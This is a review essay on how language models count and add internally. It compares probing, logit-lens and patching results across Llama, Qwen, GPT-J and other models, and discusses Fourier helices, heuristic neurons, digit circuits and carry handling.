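*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) asked models to count the words in lists such as "apple apple apple", with only spaces between the words. When the list had ten apples, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B answered correctly. Yet in Llama 3.2 1B, a linear probe could predict the count almost perfectly from every layer after the embedding.

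In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and most models did little better than guessing. Qwen2.5 3B nearly always answered 1. Yet probes at the word's last token recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers. The probes worked on words they had not been fitted on, so they had not simply memorised the count for each word. The models may have memorised the counts, though, because knowing how "apple" is spelled can include knowing that it has two p's.

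These probes may detect something that varies with the count rather than the count itself. Venkatesh fitted the probes for repeated words to 13 prompts that differed only in the number of repetitions, from 3 to 15. Each extra repetition also makes the prompt longer and slightly reduces the share of attention that any fixed token gets. A probe could use either of these to predict the count, even if the model never counted anything. The same may be true of the lists that Ait Hou and colleagues used for their probes, because common words are mostly single tokens.

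Another of Venkatesh's results strengthens this worry. He replaced the fifth of ten apples with a banana and asked for the number of apples. All five models got it wrong, including the two that had counted ten apples correctly. Qwen2.5 3B answered 10, the length of the list. Fitting probes to lists of apples and bananas that have the same length but different numbers of apples would show whether the models represent the number of apples.

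### Do late layers overwrite the count?

Both Venkatesh and Datta et al. conclude that the models work out the right count and that late layers then override it. If so, the logit lens should show the right answer just before the layer that overrides it, and removing that layer's contribution should restore the right answer.

In Llama 3.2 1B, both predictions fail. Venkatesh blames the MLP at layer 14 of 16. For every list length tested from 8 to 15, the logit lens showed 12 just before this MLP and 8 just after it, so the MLP replaced one fixed number with another. Zeroing its output changed the answers for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 words to 7, 8, 8, 8, 16 and 16, respectively. All of these are wrong, including the answer for the eight-word list, which the model had previously counted correctly.

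The result for Llama 3.2 3B is more favourable. This model normally answers 14 for lists of ten or more words, at least up to 15. Venkatesh replaced the layer-26 MLP's output with its average on lists of ten different words. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 words, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. It was never off by more than one, so it must have had a fairly good estimate of the length that the MLP normally obscures. But when Venkatesh zeroed the same MLP, the model answered correctly only for the list of eight. The logit lens also showed 10 just before this MLP for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words, so the exact count wasn't in a form that the lens could read.

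Ait Hou and colleagues tried to undo the effect of a late MLP by multiplying its output by −0.5. This corrected 20% of the errors on lists of odd length in Qwen2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B version, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. In Qwen2.5 32B, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong, so the MLP's output helps more often than it hurts.

Datta and colleagues measured how much each late component widened the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the right one. In Qwen2.5 3B, the last layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points and its MLP added 8. But the measurements cover only prompts that the model got wrong, where the right answer was 2 or 3. A component that always favours the answer 1 would appear to suppress the right answer on all of these prompts, yet it would help on prompts where the answer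 is 1. A fixed bias towards 1 would therefore explain these numbers without any mechanism that acts against the true count.

Some of the information is also lost earlier. In the same model, the probes were less accurate at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, than at the last token of the word. Datta and colleagues found no attention head that specialised in moving the count from the word to the end of the prompt. In the letter task, the late layers may therefore produce a guess because some of the information about the count has not reached the prompt's last token.

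Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, offers a rival explanation in which nothing overwrites the count. A model chooses the next token by comparing its final vector with each token's row in the unembedding matrix. In Qwen3 8B, the direction along which a probe reads the count was almost perpendicular to the rows for number tokens at every layer. The cosine between them was at most 0.032, where 0 means perpendicular. Random directions average 0.013, and a probe for the token that the model was about to write reached 0.115. On this view, the model stores the count, but along a direction that has little effect on which number token it writes.

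Garcia tested this by retraining only the rows for the digits 1 to 9. When the model had to choose among those nine digits, its accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% at counting things mentioned in a passage and from 57.7% to 99.2% at finding the length of a list. But retraining nine rows on the final vector amounts to fitting a nine-way linear probe to it. The improvement confirms that the count can be read from that vector, as the other probes had already shown, but does little to explain why the model fails to use it.

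The position Garcia tested is also a problem. When the model could choose any token there, its first choice was never the right digit, so it was probably about to write something else, such as a space. We wouldn't expect the count to be lined up for output at that point. Garcia did get a similar result in a chat format, where retraining the rows raised first-token accuracy from 22% to 99.9%. But in ordinary generation, the model with retrained rows got 0% of the passages right.

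Garcia got much better results by leaving the output rows alone and training a small adjustment to the attention weights. Accuracy in ordinary generation was 7.2% on passages before the adjustment and 83.1% on a mix of counting and addition after it. The existing rows can therefore express a count if attention delivers it in a suitable form. This suggests the model has trouble getting the count to the answer, as in the letter task, though the extra training may also have taught it a new way to count.

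## In which layers is a sum worked out?

In "23 + 48 =", the two operands are at different positions, and the model has to produce the answer at a third. Researchers who have traced two-number sums through pretrained models describe similar steps. Early layers process each operand at its own position, and a few attention heads in the middle layers copy the operands to the last position. MLPs in later layers combine them there and raise the score of the correct output token.

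Researchers agree less about what each layer does. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the answer appears at layer 16 when measured with one method and around layer 30 with another.

### From layers to single neurons

Stolfo and colleagues did an early study of how arithmetic information moves through GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. They patched the activations of one attention module or MLP at a time, at one token position, between prompts with different operands. The first layer's MLP mattered to the answer at the operand tokens. At the last token, the attention modules in layers 11 to 18 mattered, especially the one in layer 13, as did the MLPs around layer 20.

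When the two prompts had the same result, the late MLPs lost most of their influence, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. The MLPs in the second half of GPT-J, at the last token, accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale) when the results differed and 4.4% when they were equal. The share also fell steeply in three other models, for example from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia 2.8B. In GPT-J it was only 8.7% when the model just had to repeat a number from the prompt, so these MLPs don't have a large influence on every numerical answer. The figures pool all four arithmetic operations, so they don't describe addition alone.

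Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, tested single attention heads rather than a layer's whole attention part in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt without a calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to", and held all other heads fixed. Fewer than 5% of the heads mattered, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17. Some attended to the operands and others to the operation sign. MLPs had almost no effect before layer 17 and changed the right answer's score by about 10% after it. Removing the key heads cut accuracy by around 70%, while removing random heads changed it by at most about 2%.

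This method has two limitations. Both prompts contain 42 and 34, so the swap tests whether a head responds when there is a sum to work out, and only the attention patterns suggest that the heads retrieve the numbers. The method also holds the other heads fixed, so it misses any head whose effect depends on later heads. Heads before layer 12 may therefore contribute to the sum, even though the method found no important ones there.

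Zhang and colleagues also compared each MLP's output for "4 + 3 =" with the vectors for number tokens. The closest matches were 3 and 4 at layers 17 and 19, then 6 and 1 at layers 20 and 21, and then 7 at layers 22, 23, 25 and 27. At layer 23, 6 and 8 also scored highly, but their scores fell in later layers. They suggest that the model first finds the answer's approximate size and then refines it. One sum is little evidence for that, but it shows that several MLPs contribute to the same answer.

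In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) zeroed each of the 1,024 attention heads in the original Llama 7B in turn and tested the model on two-digit problems. For 976 of the heads, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. But zeroing one head in layer 17 cut accuracy on additions from 96.8% to 42.9%, and on subtractions from 94.4% to 72.3%. For division, zeroing a head in layer 14 lowered accuracy most.

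The layer 17 head was about equally important for one-digit and longer sums, and for sums with and without a carry. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that it stores parameters for remembering one-digit facts such as 5 + 2 = 7. But a head that only passed on the operands would produce the same pattern, because every sum requires them.

For "3 + 5 =", they traced the head's influence to three neurons, one in each of the MLPs of layers 19, 25 and 28, all of which raise the score of "8". Zeroing the head reduced these neurons' activity by 66% to 85%. Across one-digit additions and subtractions, the model lost only 3.9% of its accuracy when they kept 99 neurons in layers 17 to 31 and disabled the other 165,000 or so. They chose the 99 neurons separately for each problem, by how much each neuron contributed to that problem's answer, so the set could differ between problems.

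The study also supports the first step of the route, because early MLPs seem to add information about the operands that attention later moves. Some early neurons write vectors that resemble number or operation words only after an attention layer has transformed them. Disabling 1,953 such neurons in the first 16 layers cut accuracy by 53.9%, compared with 2.6% for the same number of random neurons.

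Training an early layer can improve arithmetic that the model does in later layers. Yu and Ananiadou added a small trainable component to one attention layer at a time. Accuracy on two-digit problems rose from 63% to about 90% when the component was in any of layers 1 to 9, and rose less when it was in a deeper layer. The components in early layers helped largely by making the answer neurons in later layers more active.

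Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar circuit in Llama 3 8B. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over many problems, the circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. Within the middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of that performance. A linear probe that chose among 1,000 possible answers did well only at the last position, from layer 16 on.

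Nikankin and colleagues infer that the MLPs from layer 16 on write the answer. But a probe of this kind can add the operands itself, so layer 16 may only be where both operands have arrived. The probe's failure elsewhere is more informative. It would probably have worked at the second operand's position if that position had also held the first operand precisely enough, so the model seems to bring the two numbers together only at the "=".

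### Four stages in Llama 3

Yan's *Addition in Four Movements* follows what becomes readable in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 23+48 = ". It describes four stages:

1. Probes learn to tell apart $a+b$, $b+a$ and $a+a$, where $a$ is the larger number. After training on two-digit sums, they are nearly perfect on four-digit sums by layer 14.
2. Probes for carries improve from about layer 14, and probes for the sum improve sharply around layer 16. Both are nearly perfect by layer 19.
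3. Probes for the separate digits of the sum become reliable only after layer 28.
4. The logit lens first ranks the right answer top somewhere between layers 23 and 31. In a test of 1,000 sums, this happened most often at layer 30, for 45.4% of them.

The probes for the first two stages could work from the operands alone, so their success doesn't show that the model is partway through a calculation. Telling $a+b$ from $b+a$ only requires checking which number is larger, and a linear probe can do that by subtracting. A carry from the ones column depends on whether two digits add up to at least 10, which a linear probe can also compute from the digits.

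No linear probe, however, can always get the ones digit of the sum from operands that the model stores separately, so the digit probes are the best evidence here that the model has combined the numbers. They succeed in much later layers than the probes for the sum. Some of that delay may come from the probes themselves, because Yan had 1,000 problems for the digit probes and 4,000 for each group of sums. Yan acknowledges that all of this evidence is correlational.

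Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, then intervened on the base version of the same model, taking two problems with different sums and copying the last token's vector from the first into the second. The model never gave the first problem's answer when the vector was copied at layer 16 or earlier, and always gave it from layer 17 on. Copying the vectors at all the other positions instead transferred the answer about 99% of the time up to layer 16 and almost never afterwards.

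Removing attention gave the same boundary. Accuracy fell to about zero when attention was removed from layer 17 onward, but the model still got at least 99.9% of the sums right when it was removed only from layer 18 onward. For these sums, then, layer 17 is the last layer in which the last position needs to receive information from other positions. After that layer, the MLPs alone finish the computation at the last position.

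The vector copied at layer 17 may hold two operands that the model has yet to add, so the sum may not exist there yet. But the result does show that whatever reached the last position earlier had little influence. When Yan copied all the other positions at layer 16, the last token still held a vector from a different problem, but the model almost always gave the copied problem's answer. Yet the probes in the earlier study could compare the operands at the last token by layer 14. The two versions of Llama had different training, but the most likely explanation is that some information about the operands arrives early and the model doesn't use it for the answer.

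Yan also edited single digits of the result after layer 17. Changing 423 to 453, for example, means subtracting a direction that represents a 2 in the tens place and adding the direction for a 5. Such edits worked in layers 24 to 26, among others, so the layers after those respond to the digits of a result.

The direction for a digit depends more on the neighbouring digits in later layers. At layer 17, the directions for a given total in the ones column were nearly the same whatever the tens digits were, with an average cosine of 0.94. By layer 28, the average cosine had fallen to 0.41. Directions learned from sums with a particular neighbouring digit usually failed on sums with a different one, unless Yan first rotated them to fit. The model may be merging the columns because it has to output the whole three-digit number as one token.

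### What attention and MLPs each contribute

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied the logit lens after attention and after the MLP in every layer. Their main model was GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. They used additions and subtractions with numbers up to 520, each of which is a single token.

After attention in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, the lens put 87% to 99% of the probability on numbers. The first operand was the top prediction after attention in at least one layer for 49% of the larger sums, and the second operand for 45%. Neither appeared among the top predictions after any MLP. The right answer built up after the MLPs from about layer 35, with a final jump at layer 44. For sums below 100, the answer emerged as early as layer 26. Baeumel and colleagues describe this as a division of labour in which attention brings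 in the operands and the MLPs combine them.

Baeumel and colleagues did not find the same division between attention and the MLPs in GPT-2 XL, which got 8% of the small sums right and none of the larger ones. Its predictions after attention and after the MLPs looked alike, and the operands appeared after both. They suggest that the division is crucial for successful arithmetic. But the study compares only one model that is good at arithmetic with one that is poor at it, and the good one, GPT-NeoX-20B, is also far larger. Because GPT-2 XL hardly ever produces the right answer, it is also impossible to observe its MLPs building one up, so the missing division may be a result of the failure and not its cause.

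In 64% of cases, only one of the two operands ever ranked first. Baeumel and colleagues propose that the model treats this operand as the input to a function and gradually transforms the other, which it stores less explicitly. A simpler possibility is that the model stores both operands in a form that the lens often can't decode.

Their own interventions show that the operator begins to influence the answer more than 20 layers before the lens reliably shows it. They swapped the attention output at the last token between problems that differed in one operand or in the operator, and they conclude that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings information about the operands and operator to that token. At layer 14, swapping in the output from a subtraction cut the probability of the right sum by more than 30%, but the lens didn't reliably show a plus sign until layer 37.

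### Four views of the same layer

An exchange between researchers in 2026 allows a direct comparison of methods, although it concerns products more than sums. An experimenter wanted to find out how Qwen2.5 7B, a 28-layer model, solves problems such as 7 × 24 = 168, which it answers one digit at a time. The experimenter used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal vectors in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the tool.

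At layer 20, the methods disagreed about how much of the answer was there:

- The descriptions usually mentioned some other multiplication, such as 2 × 8 = 16 when Qwen was about to write the 6 of 168. In 90.5% of cases, its stated result had Qwen's next digit in the right place.
- A linear probe picked the output digit 50.8% of the time, and had it among its top three guesses 90% of the time.
- The logit lens gave the digit almost no probability.
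- A researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team replaced Qwen's vectors with vectors from problems that had a different answer. Qwen rarely gave the new answer.

When the Anthropic researcher made the same replacement in later layers, the model switched to the new answer between layers 22 and 24. The logit lens readout had barely begun to change by layer 24.

The descriptions may be ahead because the describer is a language model that can do arithmetic, so it could finish a calculation that Qwen had only started. But for 137 digits that Qwen got wrong, the description contained Qwen's wrong digit 64% of the time and the correct digit only once, so the describer was not simply solving the problems itself.

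The probe's confidence was about the same at layer 5 as at layer 20. The Anthropic researcher doubts that Qwen had calculated anything by layer 5, and suspects that attention had already spread information about the operands, which the probe then combined. A probe can narrow down the answer without multiplying. For instance, if either operand is even, the product must be even, which rules out half of the possible last digits. The researcher prefers patching because it tests whether the model itself can use the information.

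Patching can also locate different steps in the computation, depending on the vector used. A vector copied from a single problem can change the answer as soon as it contains the operands. Averaging the vectors from many problems with the same answer removes most of the detail about particular operands, so the average vector should change the answer only once later layers can use a finished result. The Anthropic researcher tried both replacements, and neither had much effect at layer 20. Qwen was therefore probably still reading the original operands at that layer, or had yet to read them, which would put its delivery much later than Llama 3's.

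### How far the layers agree

The table gives each layer as a share of the model's depth. Some papers number the first layer 0 and others 1, so the percentages can be off by up to 4 points.

| Model | Method | What it detects | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Swapping attention outputs | Operands reaching the last token | 11–18 of 28 | 39–64% |
| GPT-J | Swapping MLP outputs | Information about the result | 19–20 of 28 | 68–71% |
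| Llama 2 7B | Swapping head outputs | Heads that matter for arithmetic | 12–17 of 32 | 38–53% |
| Llama 7B | Zeroing heads | Most important head for addition | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | Linear probe | Answer becoming readable | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | Copying the last token's vector | Last token controlling the answer | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Linear probe | Sum readable almost perfectly | 19 of 32 | 59% |
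| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Linear probe | Separate digits of the sum | 28 of 32 | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Logit lens | Answer first ranking top | 23–31 of 32 | 72–97% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Swapping attention outputs | Operands and operator reaching the last token | 12–19 of 44 | 27–43% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Logit lens | Answer emerging, larger sums | 35–44 of 44 | 80–100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (products) | Replacing vectors | New answer taking over | 22–24 of 28 | 79–86% |

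Studies that measure more than one event during addition find the same order. Information about the operands reaches the last token first, then information about the result appears, and finally the answer becomes visible with the logit lens. Much of the apparent disagreement about which layers do the addition therefore comes from using "addition" to refer to different events.

The operands also arrive at nearly the same relative depth in the Llama models, about halfway through the layers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, places an addition module just after that point, in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. But these models have similar designs, so their results are not independent evidence. The operands arrive earlier in GPT-NeoX-20B and probably later in Qwen2.5 7B, though multiplication may account for some of that delay.

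Models of different sizes don't always do arithmetic at the same fraction of their depth. Zhang and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the MLPs' contribution to the right answer began to climb at about layer 18, 56% of the way through the model. In the 13B version, which has 40 layers, it also began to climb at about layer 18, which is only 45% of the way through.

For sums below 1,000 in Llama 3 8B, the MLPs most likely do the adding at the last token, somewhere between layer 17 and the high twenties. No experiment here narrows this down to one layer, and traces of single sums suggest that several MLPs contribute. Longer sums may work differently, because when an answer takes several tokens, the model runs a new forward pass for each one, and attention can retrieve the operands again each time.

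## How are two numbers turned into their sum?

Once attention has brought 36 and 59 to the "=" in "36 + 59 =", the MLPs there have to produce 95. How they can do this depends on how the model's vectors encode numbers.

To add two numbers, GPT-J must use something more precise than positions along a straight line. A line would be the simplest way to represent numbers, with equal steps between consecutive numbers, and addition would then only require adding two vectors. But 95 and 96 would lie very close together, so a small imprecision would make the answer wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested this on GPT-J. A straight line fitted the model's vectors for 0 to 99 almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, yet adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself gets over 80% of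 them right.

### Adding by rotating

Fourier features encode a number by its positions on several circles. A circle of period 10 has ten evenly spaced positions, one for each remainder after division by 10, so 6, 36 and 156 share a position. On a circle of period $T$, the number $a$ sits at an angle of $360° \times a/T$. Starting at the angle of one number and rotating by the angle of another gives the angle of their sum.

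| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total angle | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, same as 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, same as 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The circle of period 100 already gives 95, but its positions are only 3.6° apart, so 94 and 96 are easy to confuse with 95. The circles with shorter periods separate them clearly. On the circle of period 2, for example, 94 and 96 are both on the opposite side from 95. All four circles give the same remainders for 195 as for 95, so a model also needs a rough estimate of the answer's size.

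A model stores the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself. If $\alpha = 2\pi a/T$ and $\beta = 2\pi b/T$, the position of the sum is

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

On the circle of period 10, 36 has a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of −0.59, and 59 has a cosine of 0.81 and a sine of −0.59. The first formula gives −1, which is the cosine of 180°, the position of 5.

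Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, proposed that a small transformer trained on modular addition adds numbers by combining rotations. Zhong and colleagues later named this method the Clock algorithm. Rotations in a plane commute, so turning by 36 steps and then 59 ends in the same place as turning by 59 and then 36. A model with this design therefore gets both orders right without having to learn that order doesn't matter.

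The difficult part is multiplying cosines and sines, because adding vectors with fixed weights cannot produce a product of two inputs. The Pizza algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues found in other small transformers, instead starts by adding the two positions as vectors. The result points halfway between them. For 36 and 59 on the circle of period 10, this direction is 270°, and doubling the angle gives 540°, or 180° again. This method also treats the operands alike, but it fails on any circle where the two positions are opposite each other, because the vectors cancel out and leave no direction to double.

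### What the helix explains

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, mainly using a version of GPT-2 trained further on addition. They found that the model's MLPs mostly used long periods to estimate the size of the answer, while attention mostly used short periods to find exact remainders, such as whether the answer is even. Models trained on addition from scratch used only the long periods and were less accurate. Giving such a model a pretrained model's token vectors restored its performance.

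Later work suggests that Fourier structure can emerge without pretraining. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that this structure is universal in language models, but that in models trained only on addition, the tokeniser determines whether it emerges.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models without training them further. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They describe the vector for a number $a$ as

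$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

where the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's vectors. With a single circle, this shape would be a spiral staircase, going round as it rises. The rising part fits with the earlier finding by Zhu and colleagues that linear probes can read a number's value. GPT-J's vectors showed clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

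To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran a sum with the wrong first operand and replaced that operand's vector with the one the fitted helix gives for the right operand. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's own vector for the right operand. The helix's circles without its line raised the score by 6.83, and a polynomial in $a$ by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the result isn't due just to the number of adjustable parameters. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including integer division, so the vectors probably also encode numbers in other ways.

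At the "=", a helix for the sum $a+b$ also fitted the vectors well. The helix's circles are better evidence of addition than an ordinary linear probe for the sum. Across all pairs from 0 to 99, a cosine of $a+b$ with one of these periods is uncorrelated with anything that depends on $a$ alone or $b$ alone, so storing the two operands side by side would not produce it.

In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the operands' helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the test sums right. Replacing these neurons' inputs with fitted periodic functions preserved about three quarters of their performance.

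They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the angle formulas, but a model using the Pizza algorithm would start and finish with the same circles. The evidence that GPT-J encodes numbers on circles when it adds is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it rotates them. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and Llama may use additional methods. The circles still matter in Llama, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that it reuses them for months and days.

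GPT-J's mistakes also fit this picture. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark point to the final scores, which rise and fall with a period of 10, so that a pattern that raises the score for 95 also raises the scores for 85 and 105. Missed carries don't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, because those answers were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

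### Many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues argue instead that a model adds by combining many narrow rules. They found a circuit in Llama 3 8B and plotted how strongly each of its important neurons responds to every pair of operands. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when an operand is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, or when the two operands are equal. Each adds a little to the right answer's score, and these contributions together determine the model's answer.

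An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less, so the neurons have selective effects. However, the researchers chose the list of possible rules by looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that it reflects human ideas of what a rule looks like.

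Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so its errors don't come from a shortage of rules. But the matching neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer's score on the problems it got wrong.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for these neurons in sums written as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set common to all three. When a model solved a sum in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. This shows that the neurons affect the answer in every format, but not that they calculate it, because they are in layer 16 or later and the copied activity may already contain the answer.

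### Digit by digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found that probes recover a number's separate digits better than its exact value. Models' wrong answers also tended to have few wrong digits rather than be close in value to the correct answer. If the correct answer is 347, a model might be more likely to answer 447, which has one wrong digit, than 352, which is much closer in value but has two wrong digits.

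Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested whether models also calculate the digits separately. For each digit of the answer, they identified MLP neurons whose activity depended on that column of the sum. Then they ran a model on 347 + 231 (= 578), but replaced the activity of the ones-digit neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 (= 773). If these neurons control only the last digit, the answer should change from 578 to 573.

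In Llama 3 8B, these interventions produced exactly the predicted answer for 51% of the sums when they targeted the ones digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The effects were about half as large in the 70B version. The groups of neurons were much bigger than the circuit Nikankin and colleagues describe. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60% of a layer's MLP neurons belonged to one of the groups, whereas 1.5% were enough to preserve most of the model's performance in the earlier study. So the columns are partly separate, but many of the neurons in each group may not be essential.

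### Rough size and exact last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They approximate the model's MLPs with 30 million features, each meant to respond to something recognisable, and describe two parallel paths. One combines "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other contains a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together the paths produce 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

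This method needs no separate step to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes it. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer. The feature for 6 and 9 also responds when the 9 comes first, as expected if the model uses the commutativity of addition.

A model has a reason to use features for particular pairs of digits. Like a linear probe, a single neuron that reads two separately stored operands cannot detect all the pairs that sum to 5 and no others. If it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. But a model can first detect the individual pairs and then combine them in a later layer.

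Lindsey and colleagues tested the feature for adding 6 and 9 in a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, where Haiku has to work out that the year is 1995. When they replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which supports the idea that the feature helps choose the last digit. But these features only approximate Haiku's computation, and the researchers found the method satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

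When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The circuit works differently, so a model's own account is poor evidence of how it adds.

### Which accounts really conflict

Several of these descriptions are compatible. The circles describe how vectors encode numbers, and the rules describe what individual neurons do with those numbers. A neuron that responds to even results reads the circle of period 2, and one that responds to results ending in 5 reads a single position on the circle of period 10, where each position corresponds to a ones digit. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 reads a stretch of the line or an arc of a larger circle. Haiku's last-digit path plays the same role as a short period, and its rough-size path plays the same role as a long one.

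Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only part of the mechanism, because neurons also follow other kinds of rules. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that many of these rules are parts of digit circuits. In a small sample, they found that the ones group included a neuron for even results and the hundreds group included a neuron for results from 900 to 999.

The accounts conflict over whether there is a single procedure. The Clock algorithm applies the same operation to every pair of operands, whereas a collection of rules can work well for some pairs and badly for others. Settling this would require finding the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The accounts also differ on the roles of attention and the MLPs. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the exact remainders to attention, while in GPT-J attention mainly delivers the operands and the MLPs combine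 them. These results come from different models, so both could be correct.

Sums with carries could help distinguish between the accounts. To compute 36 + 59 on a circle of period 100, rotating 59 steps from 36 lands on 95 without a carry. A circuit that adds only the tens digits gets 3 + 5 = 8 and needs the carry from the ones digits to get 9. Most of the digit experiments avoided this problem by using sums without carries.

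Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues ran a model on 347 + 231 and replaced the activity of its ones neurons with their activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 = 12. The model's answer shifted from 578 mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, and much less towards 582, which includes the carry. They conclude that separate mechanisms handle carries. The tens neurons may also compute the carry themselves from the original operands, which were still available to them and whose ones digits produce no carry.

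### Writing the first digit before the carry

On paper, people add from right to left so that each carry is ready when they need it, but language models write the leading digit first. In 147 + 255 = 402, the leading digit is 4 only because the ones add up to 12. The 1 carried from the ones raises the tens from 9 to 10, which carries a 1 into the hundreds.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models use only the next column to the right to predict whether a digit will receive a carry. This is enough for 147 + 293, where the tens add up to 13 and produce a carry whatever the ones are. It is not enough for 147 + 255, where the tens add up to 9, so the leading digit could be 3 or 4 depending on whether the ones produce a carry.

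Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit per token, both did well on the leading digit of a sum when the tens column alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds. They often got it wrong when the tens added up to 9, even in sums such as 256 + 142, where there is no carry. When the models were about to write the hundreds digit, linear probes could never read the ones digit of the answer with more than 24% accuracy. This shows that the models had not worked out the ones digit, but to get the hundreds digit right they would need to know only whether the ones produce a carry.

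A strict one-column limit seems slightly too pessimistic, since the models probably make some use of columns further to the right. Under that limit, a model would get about 95% of leading digits right if it guessed whenever the two digits it could see summed to 9, and about 95.5% if it always assumed no carry in those cases. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4%, close to what the models achieved, because they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. In fact, 9 is the most common sum and occurs for 10 of the 100 digit pairs. Without an example in the prompt, Mistral got 94.6% right and Gemma 97.1%. With one example, they got 97.5% and 98.0%.

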